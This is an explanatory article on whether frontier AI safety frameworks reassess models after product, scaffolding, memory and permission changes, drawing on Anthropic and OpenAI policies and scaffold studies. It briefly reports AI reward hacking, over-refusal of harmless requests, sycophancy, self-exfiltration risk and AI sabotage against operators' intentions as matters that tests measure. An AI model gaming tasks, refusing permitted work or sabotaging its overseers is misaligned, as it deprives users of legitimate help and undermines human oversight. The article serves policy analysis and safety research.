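# Do frontier AI safety frameworks review product and scaffolding changes, or only new models?

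## What is a frontier safety framework, and what is a change that leaves the model alone?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out when it will test its most capable models for the ability to cause severe harm, and what it will do about the results. Such harms include helping someone build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with a published framework, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Developers use different names for these frameworks, including Responsible Scaling Policy at Anthropic, Preparedness Framework at OpenAI, and AGI Readiness Policy at Magic, a coding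 company.

Companies first published these documents as voluntary promises, but the law now requires some of them. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but notes that what legally counts as a violation remains unclear. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says California's law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. The exact wording of a framework therefore matters more than it used to, and that wording still changes. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was replacing a text that mostly dated from December 2023.

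### From trigger to decision

Most frameworks set up roughly the same sequence. It begins with a trigger, an event or condition that requires the developer to make a new assessment, such as finishing the training of a new model. The developer then tests what the model can do in dangerous areas and compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Those might be tighter security to prevent theft of the model's files, or filters and monitoring on what users can get out of the model. Finally, somebody decides whether the company may release the model or, in the worst case, continue training it.

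Stelling and colleagues describe the middle of this sequence as an "if-then" relationship: if a measure of risk reaches one level, a measure of protection has to reach another. They also want the thresholds to include a safety margin, or headroom, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A developer that leaves headroom acts when a test result is still some distance below the danger level, to allow for improvements that come after the test.

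OpenAI's Astra model went through the whole sequence in public in 2026. Constantin reported that in August OpenAI concluded Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, and paused work on it. After more testing, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that it now believed the model met the threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards. The company described an ability to find previously unknown security holes and turn them into attacks on a wide range of hardened targets without human guidance, provided that the model had "the right tools and access".

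The label applies to the model, but it describes the danger the model poses once somebody has equipped it with tools or other scaffolding.

### Model, scaffold and system

The model is the trained network, defined by its weights, the numbers learned in training. By itself, a model takes in text (or images) and produces text. It can't open a file or keep information from one conversation to the next.

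The scaffold is the software around the model. It writes the prompts, runs the model in a loop so that one output leads to the next step, passes the model's requests to tools, and stores the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared several scaffolds with "bare" models. One of them splits a question into pieces, sends each piece to a separate call of the model, and has a final call assemble an answer. Most of the calls never receive the full question, so the scaffold changes what the model is responding to.

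The two together, along with the permissions they run under, form a system, which is what people use. A system's affordances are the things it can reach or do because of how someone has deployed it, such as sending email or deleting files. The same model can have almost no affordances in a chat window and many in a coding agent.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, split an AI system into frozen weights and a scaffold that can change. They compare the weights to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to his workshop, where better tools extend what the hands can do without making them more dexterous. They assume that a better scaffold widens what the system can achieve and that the weights set an ultimate ceiling. They acknowledge that nobody has measured either assumption in the form they need, and they propose the decisive experiment without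 running it. This matters little for the definition, because the weights are distinct from the rest of the system whatever the size of the scaffold's effect.

A product change is a change to a deployed system that does not alter the model's weights. This excludes further training, even when a company quietly ships the result as an update. It also excludes test-time training, which adjusts the weights while the model is in use.

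### Four kinds of product change

The most familiar change that leaves the model alone is adding memory, a store of notes that an assistant can consult in later conversations. If a user mentions a nut allergy in March, the assistant can leave peanuts out of a recipe in June. Memory also lets a long task continue over many sessions, and it lets a mistaken or malicious instruction persist after the conversation that introduced it.

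Tool integrations connect the system to other software. For example, a user might link an assistant to their email and calendar and tell it to book a dentist appointment. The model could already draft a message to the dentist, but the integration lets the system send it.

An agent that runs in the background can work without a person starting or watching each task. For example, a shopkeeper might set an agent to check the stock at six every morning and reorder whatever is low. If the agent misreads a number and orders four hundred boxes of candles, the shopkeeper won't find out until nine.

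Permission defaults determine what a system may do without asking the user. Suppose a coding assistant has always needed approval before running a command, and an update makes approval automatic. The update gives the assistant no new abilities, because it could already run the same command with approval.

These changes don't all raise the same concern. Memory and tools may let a system complete tasks it couldn't before, which a capability test can in principle detect. A looser permission default removes a check without changing what the system is able to do, so a threshold based on ability alone will miss the change, however well the developer runs the test.

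In one edge case, the scaffold changes without anyone releasing anything. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of a coding agent stuck on an unreliable software test. The agent writes a small script to isolate the problem and keeps it for later rounds. It can then check repairs that it couldn't check at the start, even though its weights haven't changed. A rule that applies only to product launches wouldn't cover this change either.

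### How a test runs, and when

A scaffold can enter a safety framework by two routes, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

The scaffold can affect how a developer runs a test. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, and giving the model a good scaffold is a standard part of it. Without elicitation, a test may badly understate what the model can do once somebody equips it properly. The scaffold can also affect when a developer runs a test, if a change to the scaffold is itself a trigger for testing.

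A framework can require thorough elicitation when a new model is tested without requiring another assessment when the software around the model changes. For example, a policy could oblige a company to test every new model with the best existing agent software, but to test only new models. The company could then rebuild the software around a model every week for a year without having to reassess it.

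METR's catalogue of what frameworks contain treats elicitation and the timing of evaluations as separate commitments. It finds a commitment on elicitation in seven of the twelve policies and one on timing in nine. Magic and Naver, a South Korean internet company, have a commitment on timing but none on elicitation. A timing commitment doesn't necessarily mean that a product change can trigger an evaluation. In the passages METR reproduces from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, affordances appear both among the things a good evaluation should elicit and among the things that could define when a developer runs a lighter evaluation.

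Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that current frameworks are much stronger on the first route. They note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both commit to testing with good scaffolds, but that reassessment mostly follows training events, so a scaffold rewritten between assessments goes unexamined. They also point to an exception in OpenAI's policy, which has language covering some agentic systems.

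One could reasonably argue that a later product feature needs no new test if the developer already tested the model with safeguards switched off and a stronger scaffold than any it will ever sell, since the feature only gives users part of what the test covered. This argument works as long as the test setup really does exceed the later product, which is easier to believe for a feature launched a month after the test than for one launched a year after. OpenAI itself treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. The argument is also only about what the model is able to do. A test in a sealed environment can establish that a model can write working attack code without showing how the system will behave with standing access to a customer's servers and nobody watching.

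Safeguards can go out of date in the same way. Stelling and colleagues observe that a model may need new protections when scaffolding in the outside world improves, even if the model's own capabilities stay the same.

### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has several parts, and a framework can be strict about one and loose about another. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, contains a short example.

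An event can trigger a review. OpenAI's examples are further training of the model, a serious incident, and cases where "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". Some frameworks also require a review after a set number of months, even if no such event has occurred.

There is also a test of whether the event matters enough to reassess the model, because no company will do so after every minor interface change. OpenAI's test is whether the basis for considering the risks acceptable "has been materially undermined", which is a matter of judgement. Anthropic's policy, as METR recorded it in 2025, used numerical thresholds of a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. Effective compute expresses a gain in performance as the extra training compute that would have produced it. Numbers are easier to check, but a measure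 based on training compute is an odd way to assess a new permission setting.

In the passage on updates, OpenAI refers to whoever applies the test only as "we". Elsewhere in the document, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that inform the company's justification for accepting a risk. When the standard is a judgement, it matters a good deal who applies it, because that person may also want the product to ship.

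The process also produces a document, in this case an updated Model Report, which follows a new risk assessment and applies to models under the EU's AI Act. The type of document varies by developer and occasion. A system card accompanies a model or product at launch and reports its safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which its policy has required since February 2026, periodically cover the risks of its deployed models. If the only record of a decision stays inside the company, outsiders can't tell whether the company examined a change and found it harmless or never examined it.

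Frameworks also describe some actions as optional. OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points, so it would break no promise if it never ran them. Stelling and colleagues found such discretionary wording in most of the frameworks they graded, often for significant actions such as pausing development.

### A test case

A hypothetical company sells a coding assistant. Before launch, the company assessed the underlying model with a strong scaffold, let it run commands freely inside a sealed test environment, and found it below every threshold. The model had less freedom in the launched product than in the test. A programmer opened a session, typed a request, and approved each command before it ran. The assistant kept nothing after the programmer closed the session.

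Eight months later, the company ships an update to all its customers. The model's weights are identical, but the assistant now keeps notes from one session to the next. It can also start by itself on a schedule and work until it finishes. By default, it runs shell commands without asking. The shell is a text interface through which users and programs give a computer commands, including commands to install software, copy data elsewhere or erase a disk. No incident has occurred, and the company has not repeated its dangerous-capability tests on the updated assistant.

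The original test already let the model run commands freely, so the company can fairly claim that its elicitation covered the permission change. But the test did not cover eight months of accumulated notes or a real customer's machine with passwords on it. The three features arrive together here, but a company could as easily release them over three quarters, each small enough to seem immaterial compared with the previous release.

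The case raises several questions about any given framework. Does any of these features, or the three combined, count as an event under the framework's text? If so, who decides whether they matter, and by what standard? If that person decides they don't, does anyone have to write down the reasons?

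## How much can a scaffold or a new permission change what a model does?

The company with the coding assistant could reasonably skip a second assessment if changes to software and permissions never changed the risk much. The evidence on this depends heavily on what one measures. A scaffold can change a system's capability, meaning how many tasks it completes, and its behaviour, such as whether it refuses a harmful request. A permission changes what the system can reach without asking anyone. These effects vary separately, so a scaffold that doesn't change behaviour may still add a good deal of capability, or the reverse.

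### Putting improvements into units of training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) gives a rough answer for capability. It surveys techniques that improve a model after its initial training, including tools, prompting methods and scaffolds. Developers had tested these techniques on different benchmarks, where a five-point gain can mean very different things, so the survey converts each gain into a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same improvement without the technique.

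One of the survey's examples is LATS, a scaffold that has a model write code, test it, reflect on what went wrong and explore several solutions as branches of a tree. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 inside LATS scored higher than GPT-4 given only a few solved examples in its prompt. Common estimates put the training of GPT-3.5 at about 2 × 10²⁴ operations and that of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten times as many. Because GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, the gain from LATS is equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training computation. LATS required no training, but it used much more computation to run. It tried five candidates at each of up to eight levels of the tree and called the model twice for each, so one problem took about 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 times the computation of a single answer.

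Tools produced similar gains on some tasks and almost none on others. Toolformer, a small model with a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and a few other tools, had a gain of more than 20 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. It barely improved on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. WebGPT, which gave GPT-3 a web browser, had a gain of about 13 on a set of questions needing long answers. Both systems needed further training, at roughly 0.1% and 0.01% of the original compute, so unlike LATS, neither would count as a product change in the sense used here. This difference matters less today, because current models usually come already trained to call tools, and a company can connect a new tool without changing the weights.

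Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. If extra training compute hardly helps on a benchmark, almost any technique will appear to be worth an enormous amount of compute. They estimated the gain from LATS on one question-answering benchmark at about 400, for example, by drawing a line through two data points. A gain of 10 on short programming problems is also much narrower than a tenfold increase in training compute, which tends to improve a model on many kinds of tasks. So that gain doesn't show that LATS alone would have triggered a new assessment under Anthropic's 2025 policy, even though it exceeds the fourfold rise in effective compute in that policy.

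The unit also can't be used when a bare model can't attempt the task. The survey describes a system in which Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to web search, a code interpreter and a liquid-handling robot, so that a one-line request could lead to an actual chemical synthesis. No amount of extra training would let a model that only produces text move liquid between containers, so there is no C′ to calculate for an affordance like the robot.

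### The same model in different scaffolds

More recent work keeps the model fixed and changes the software around it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The simplest scaffold was ReAct, a loop in which the model reasons, acts, reads the result and repeats. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a complete plan before carrying it out. Starace registered the predictions in advance and ran 139 questions three times with each pairing of model and scaffold, completing 5,907 of 6,255 planned runs.

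On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst. That gap excludes runs affected by a software fault on the provider's side, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers. On the same questions, the gap was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and only 6 for GPT-5.5. Among Anthropic's models, the strongest gained the most on the harder questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.

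Opus did worst in ReAct, which had a web browser instead of the search tool in the other two scaffolds, and lacked their text editor. Some of the 28 points may therefore come from the tools. This is a flaw in a comparison of scaffold designs, but it matters less for product changes, since an update could easily swap tools too. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which is a bigger limitation because a scaffold that forces a model to plan might add less when the model already plans at length.

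Coding benchmarks show gaps of roughly the same size. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) identifies the model and scaffold behind each entry on the public leaderboard of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 points. Among scaffolds that appeared with at least two models, the median gap was 12.0 points. Repeat submissions of the same pair differed by a median of 5.4 points, so noise and small revisions explain only part of the spread. In the most extreme case, one company submitted the same scaffold three times, each time listed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and solved 198, then 277, then 314 of 500 problems. These comparisons aren't controlled, because leaderboard teams choose their own models and tune their scaffolds to them. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking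 is hard* still reports similar differences from switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Removing tools can also increase an agent's capability. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases where only the software around the model changed. In one, the success rate of an agent from the company Vercel rose from 80% to 100% after its developers cut its tools from fifteen to two. A review process that looks only for new tools would miss such a change.

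Some comparisons find little or no effect. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's commercial coding agents would raise the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Neither agent outperformed METR's default scaffolds. This is decent evidence that a product isn't automatically a better scaffold than the one an evaluator uses, at least for those two models and that kind of task.

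How much a scaffold changes a model's performance seems to depend on the model and task in a way that nobody can yet predict. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a coding benchmark ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 was only 73.2% to 77.6%. The narrower range doesn't establish that scaffolds matter less as models improve, because scores have less room to spread out near the top of a benchmark, and Starace's results for Opus 4.7 suggest the opposite.

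*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that a new scaffold can also change which tasks a system solves without making it better overall. This hardly matters for most commercial purposes, but it could matter a lot for a safety test, because a system might start solving a dangerous task and stop solving a harmless one with no change in its score.

### Does the scaffold make a model behave worse?

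The largest controlled study of safety behaviour found that most scaffolds had small average effects, with large exceptions. Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* (first posted in March 2026, revised in October) tested six models on four benchmarks. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and refusals, where a model can fail either by helping with a harmful request or by rejecting a harmless one. Each model answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. In the second, another copy of the model criticised the answer, and the original could then revise it once. The third was the question-splitting scaffold described earlier, which Gringras calls map-reduce. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 after exclusions.

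Direct answers were safe 75.9% of the time, against 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Before collecting the data, Gringras had decided to treat any difference within two points as practically equivalent, and both ReAct and the critic passed that test. This makes the null result stronger than a simple failure to find an effect. The breakdown by model is less tidy:

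| Model | Direct, % safe | ReAct, change in points | Critic, change in points | Map-reduce, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy data) | 89.6 | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

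Much of the drop under map-reduce occurred because most of the questions were multiple choice, and the scaffold usually lost the list of possible answers when it split them up. When Gringras restored the list on a sample of 200 questions, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, and Llama 4 recovered none. So the 7.3-point drop came partly from changing the questions the models were answering. Real users seldom supply a list of answers, so an ordinary product probably wouldn't show the same drop, though a scaffold that discards part of a user's request could cause other problems.

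Scaffolds sometimes improved behaviour. The critic raised truthfulness from 83.5% to 87.6% and made models slightly less sycophantic. Map-reduce reduced GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless requests from 57.1% to 37.1%, but it also lowered Llama 4's refusals of unsafe requests from 94.4% to 83.2%. On sycophancy, the same scaffold made Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. These changes nearly cancelled out in the average, so a company that deploys only one of these models would learn almost nothing useful from it.

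The wording of an instruction can matter more than the structure of the scaffold, though few companies would consider a prompt edit a product launch. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of model calls the same and changed only how forcefully the prompts told the model to check for bias. A mild instruction changed accuracy on the bias benchmark by less than four points for every model. An aggressive one lowered accuracy for all six, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2, largely because models began to answer "cannot be determined" when the passage did contain the answer. The equivalent instruction about common misconceptions raised truthfulness scores for all six.

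Gringras tested everyday safety properties with simple scaffolds that had no access to the outside world, so we can't tell from the results whether a scaffold affects a model's willingness to help with a weapon or deceive its operator. Two other studies used conditions closer to those of working agents, and their results also differ on how much the scaffold matters.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models complied with banking conduct rules in five scaffolds, with 156 cases in each combination. The scaffold made a clear difference for two models and no detectable difference for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. One Qwen model was the most compliant of the four when a reviewer checked its work (93.6% of cases) and the least compliant when it had to look up the policy through a search tool (82.1%). The evidence that some models are more sensitive to the scaffold than others falls just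 short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) measured reward hacking, in which a system takes a shortcut to a good score without properly doing the task. Moving each model from its own company's coding agent to a shared one raised GPT-5.4's rate by 4.7 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 4.2, but neither change was statistically significant. The study had around a hundred matched comparisons for each model, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

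### When an agent rewrites its own scaffold

All of these studies use fixed scaffolds written by people, but a coding agent can also modify its own scaffold as it works. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ask whether frozen weights limit how far this self-modification can go.

Their argument starts with an agent that revises a piece of code over many rounds, and each round raises the code's quality, measured from 0 to 1. If the first draft scores V₀ and later rounds add gains of η₁, η₂ and so on, the gains must satisfy η₁ + η₂ + … ≤ 1 − V₀. A draft that starts at 0.6 can gain at most 0.4, so it could improve by 0.05 a round for eight rounds and then no further. If the improvements never stop, they must shrink towards zero.

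The real ceiling may be well below 1, because an agent can only make certain edits with the tools it has. A loop that only resamples makes the agent more likely to find the best of those edits, but it can't produce any others. Adding agents and choosing the best answer doesn't raise the ceiling above that of the best member, though the group reaches it sooner than that member would alone.

An agent that writes itself a new tool may enlarge the set of possible edits, as in the earlier example, where a script let a coding agent check repairs it previously couldn't. The ceiling then rises, and gains that were shrinking under the old tools may not keep shrinking. This step rests on two assumptions that the authors haven't measured: that a better scaffold can extend what the same weights achieve, and that the weights still set an ultimate ceiling. If both hold, a system with a frozen model must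 eventually level off, but it might improve in sudden jumps before then. The gains could also dwindle even as the set of edits grows.

The mathematics is simple, as the paper acknowledges, and a proof checker has verified it, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumptions. A safety framework needs to know whether a system can cross a particular capability threshold. The theorem doesn't show where the ultimate ceiling lies, and a ceiling above that threshold would offer little reassurance.

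The paper's data can't fill this gap. In one experiment, agents running Claude Sonnet or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 had four rounds to fix each of 55 software issues. Sonnet's average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.029 and Haiku's from 0.097 to 0.033, as the theory predicts for a fixed set of edits. But work on an issue stopped once it had passed, so solved issues counted as zero gain in later rounds and the remaining ones were harder, which alone could produce a decline. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of changed code also usually fell from one saved version to the next. The same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools existed, so it may be how people and machines edit code.

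The experiment that the authors propose but haven't run would test the first assumption by keeping the model fixed and giving it progressively more scaffolding:

- no tools at all
- the ability to run tests
- the ability to search the code as well
- the ability to write new tools during a run and keep them for later rounds

At each level, researchers would record the gain per round and the coverage, which is the share of tasks the agent solves in at least one of many attempts. If the hypothesis is right, coverage should flatten out at a higher point for levels that let the agent solve tasks it otherwise couldn't, and that point could rise during a run only when the agent writes its own tools. If coverage is the same at every level, scaffolds of this kind don't expand the set of tasks the model can solve, and the paper loses its main argument for auditing scaffolds.

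When one scaffold scores 15 points higher than another, the leaderboard doesn't show whether it solves tasks the weaker one can't, or solves on the first attempt what the weaker one would have managed on the twentieth. Even the second possibility is worrying for some kinds of misuse, because an intruder who needs twenty attempts to break into a network is much easier to notice than one who needs a single attempt.

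### Why a permission can raise risk without raising a score

A permission change can make accidents more common without changing any of these measurements. The model in the hypothetical coding assistant ran commands freely in its original test, so automatic approval wouldn't change its score.

Suppose customers' coding assistants propose 10,000 commands a day, ten of which would delete something important. If users read the approval prompts and catch nine of those ten, one command does damage each day. If approval becomes automatic, all ten do. The daily damage is then ten times as high, even though the assistants solve just as many programming problems and make mistakes at the same rate as before.

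The expected harm from accidents generally depends on how many actions a system takes, what share of them are harmful, how often someone stops a harmful action, and how much damage it does otherwise. A behavioural test can estimate the share of harmful actions. Permissions mainly affect the chance that someone stops a harmful action and the damage it can do. For example, a mistaken command does far less damage on a test machine than on a company's main database. An agent that no longer waits for approval will probably also take more actions.

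METR considers changes to scaffolding or permissions separately from capability. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged the model a low-risk improvement for two dangers, the automation of AI research and a model copying itself beyond human control. It based this on an estimated time horizon of 75 to 350 minutes, and also on there being "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". The statement about affordances is a judgement about how the model will be used, so a later update could make it out of date without changing the measured time horizon.

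The effect of loosening a permission depends on what the old check achieved. If users had been approving everything without reading it, removing the approval prompt changes little. If the company replaces the prompt with a sandbox that keeps the assistant away from valuable files, the product could be safer than before. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to examine the permission setting in the deployed product, because repeating the capability test would give the same score in every case.

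## What makes Anthropic reassess a model?

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a rule that could require an existing model to be retested on a schedule, because the software around it might have improved. Anthropic then replaced the rule with a cycle of published reports. Because a company can write a report without running a new test, product changes may not lead to retesting under this system.

### The six-month clock

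Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic ran a preliminary assessment of new and existing models "as needed" to check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. A model met that standard if it showed a fourfold rise in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. In a footnote, Anthropic counted "improved prompting and agent scaffolding" among those methods and linked to the survey by Davidson and colleagues. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, ordered a comprehensive assessment.

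Only the six-month condition covered scaffolds. A new scaffold would probably not have triggered the fourfold condition, because Anthropic defined effective compute by the performance of a pretrained model and planned to track it during pretraining. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and it ends long before anyone builds a product on the model.

Anthropic said it counted that condition in calendar time because it had no metric for estimating the effect of these improvements more precisely. The compute-equivalent gain in Davidson's survey was an obvious candidate, but it varied enormously between benchmarks. Counting calendar time avoided this problem by ignoring the size of the improvement, so six months of intense work on agents counted the same as six months of no work.

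Anthropic did have an informal estimate of the average gain from improvements made after pretraining, a factor of 3 a year. To estimate the overall pace of AI progress, Anthropic multiplied this in the same policy by 4.2 for growth in training compute and 2.8 for more efficient algorithms, which gives about 35 a year. At the rate of 3, six months of improvements after pretraining would multiply to √3, or about 1.7, and matching a fourfold rise in effective compute would take about 15 months. So on average the six-month condition was stricter than the fourfold one. But an average is little help in judging a single large change, such as the LATS scaffold.

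The interval was originally three months. Anthropic doubled it in October 2024, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. That month, Anthropic also admitted that its latest evaluations had finished three days late and that some had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026).

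This is a reasonable argument for a longer interval. If a test uses a poor scaffold, running it twice as often mostly repeats the same underestimate. But the longer interval also doubled the time a product change could go unexamined. The three-day delay also shows an advantage of fixed dates, since a company can hardly dispute whether it missed one.

The comprehensive assessment due after six months required Anthropic to test versions of the model without safety training and consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Anthropic also had to make an informal forecast of how much the results would improve with further training and elicitation before the next round. It aimed to finish testing within about a month. Under version 2.2, scaffolding therefore affected how Anthropic tested a model and, indirectly, when it did so.

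### From tests to reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped both conditions. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whereas it previously had to run internal tests at a similar interval.

For each model it covers, a Risk Report must set out Anthropic's evaluations and their results, and Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. The section on Risk Reports doesn't require Anthropic to repeat evaluations it ran before the previous report. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its discussion of capabilities often draws heavily on the system cards from each model's release. The new section also has no counterpart to the detailed elicitation rules or the footnote about scaffolding.

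The main reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the rewrite don't explain why it dropped the fourfold and six-month conditions. Anthropic said preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It also said that government action had been slow, and that the safeguards the old policy would have required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone.

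The same announcement contains a good argument for watching product changes. Anthropic recalled that language models were "essentially chat interfaces" when it wrote the first version in 2023. Models have since begun to browse the web, run code and operate computers. These abilities depend on tools as well as model weights, and each has brought new risks.

The most detailed outside analysis, Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, also concentrates on other changes and doesn't list the end of the six-month clock among them. Williams and Freund were most concerned that Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. They eventually came to a more favourable view, because they thought being honest about constraints was better than retaining a commitment the company won't follow. They also reported Anthropic's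 argument that the old policy gave it a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences would have been so burdensome.

Two of Williams and Freund's observations bear on product changes. First, version 3.0 no longer mentions cyber operations, which version 2.2 had listed as a capability under ongoing assessment. Cyber operations are arguably the most relevant danger for an agent that can run commands on other people's computers. Second, they object that the new arrangements rely largely on self-reporting, because Anthropic judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and outside review is mandatory only in narrow circumstances.

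### Section 3.1 of version 3.4

Section 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets out what a Risk Report covers and when Anthropic must publish something sooner. Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026, so its exact wording may have changed again.

A report covers every model Anthropic has deployed publicly. It also covers models used only internally if Anthropic has determined that they could pose risks of misalignment or automated research well beyond those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Old models therefore remain in scope for as long as the public can use them, which makes this rule better suited to reviewing product changes than one covering only new releases.

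The report describes the situation on a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic added this allowance in version 3.4 so that its staff wouldn't have to add very recent developments at short notice. The August 2026 report used all 30 days, with a coverage date of July 15 and publication on August 14. It would not have had to cover a feature launched on July 16. The next report is due by mid-February 2027, so Anthropic could wait seven months before publishing anything about that feature. Version 2.2 allowed a similar delay of six months plus about a month of testing, but that delay ended with a new assessment of the model.

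Anthropic must also publish an analysis between reports if it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one, within 30 days, if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those models do.

Neither test fits product changes well. Adding memory to an assistant doesn't deploy a new model, so applying the first test would mean comparing the model with itself. A new scaffold could change Anthropic's view of an internal model under the second test, which concerns risk and doesn't require a recent release. But the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes the determination, and the policy sets no deadline for considering the question.

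This gap matters more when few new models are coming out. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. During the pause, the rule for publicly deployed models will rarely apply, but the products built on existing models can still change.

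### Clauses that could still catch a product change

Anthropic's threshold for misalignment, the danger that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions, depends partly on how people deploy the system. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Such a system meets the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A company could therefore move a system closer to the threshold by giving it more passwords, without changing the model's weights.

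Anthropic's February report gives two examples of how deployment affects risk. If AI models couldn't reliably complete complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed all their work, Anthropic would consider this kind of harm very unlikely. If models routinely handled major technical work with very little oversight, it would consider the harm "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and how closely people monitored them. The two cases differ partly in what the models can do and partly in how much people supervise their work, which is the kind of thing a permission setting determines.

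However, crossing the misalignment threshold doesn't trigger a separate assessment. Anthropic commits only to describing the systems' capabilities, behaviour and monitoring in its Risk Reports, which it would publish anyway. It expects the threshold to apply mainly to systems inside large AI companies for now, and perhaps later to systems in governments, so a shopkeeper's reordering agent is far below it.

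A second clause covers mitigations, the measures that reduce a risk. If a Risk Report describes one, Anthropic must either keep its practice in line with the description or track and report "noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. Anthropic also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. This is probably the clause that best covers a looser permission default. Suppose a report argued that sabotage was unlikely partly because a person approves every command. If Anthropic then made approval automatic, it would have to disclose the change if it considered it noteworthy. The clause wouldn't apply if no report had ever mentioned the approval step. It also might not apply to a new tool, because a new tool adds an ability without removing a safeguard.

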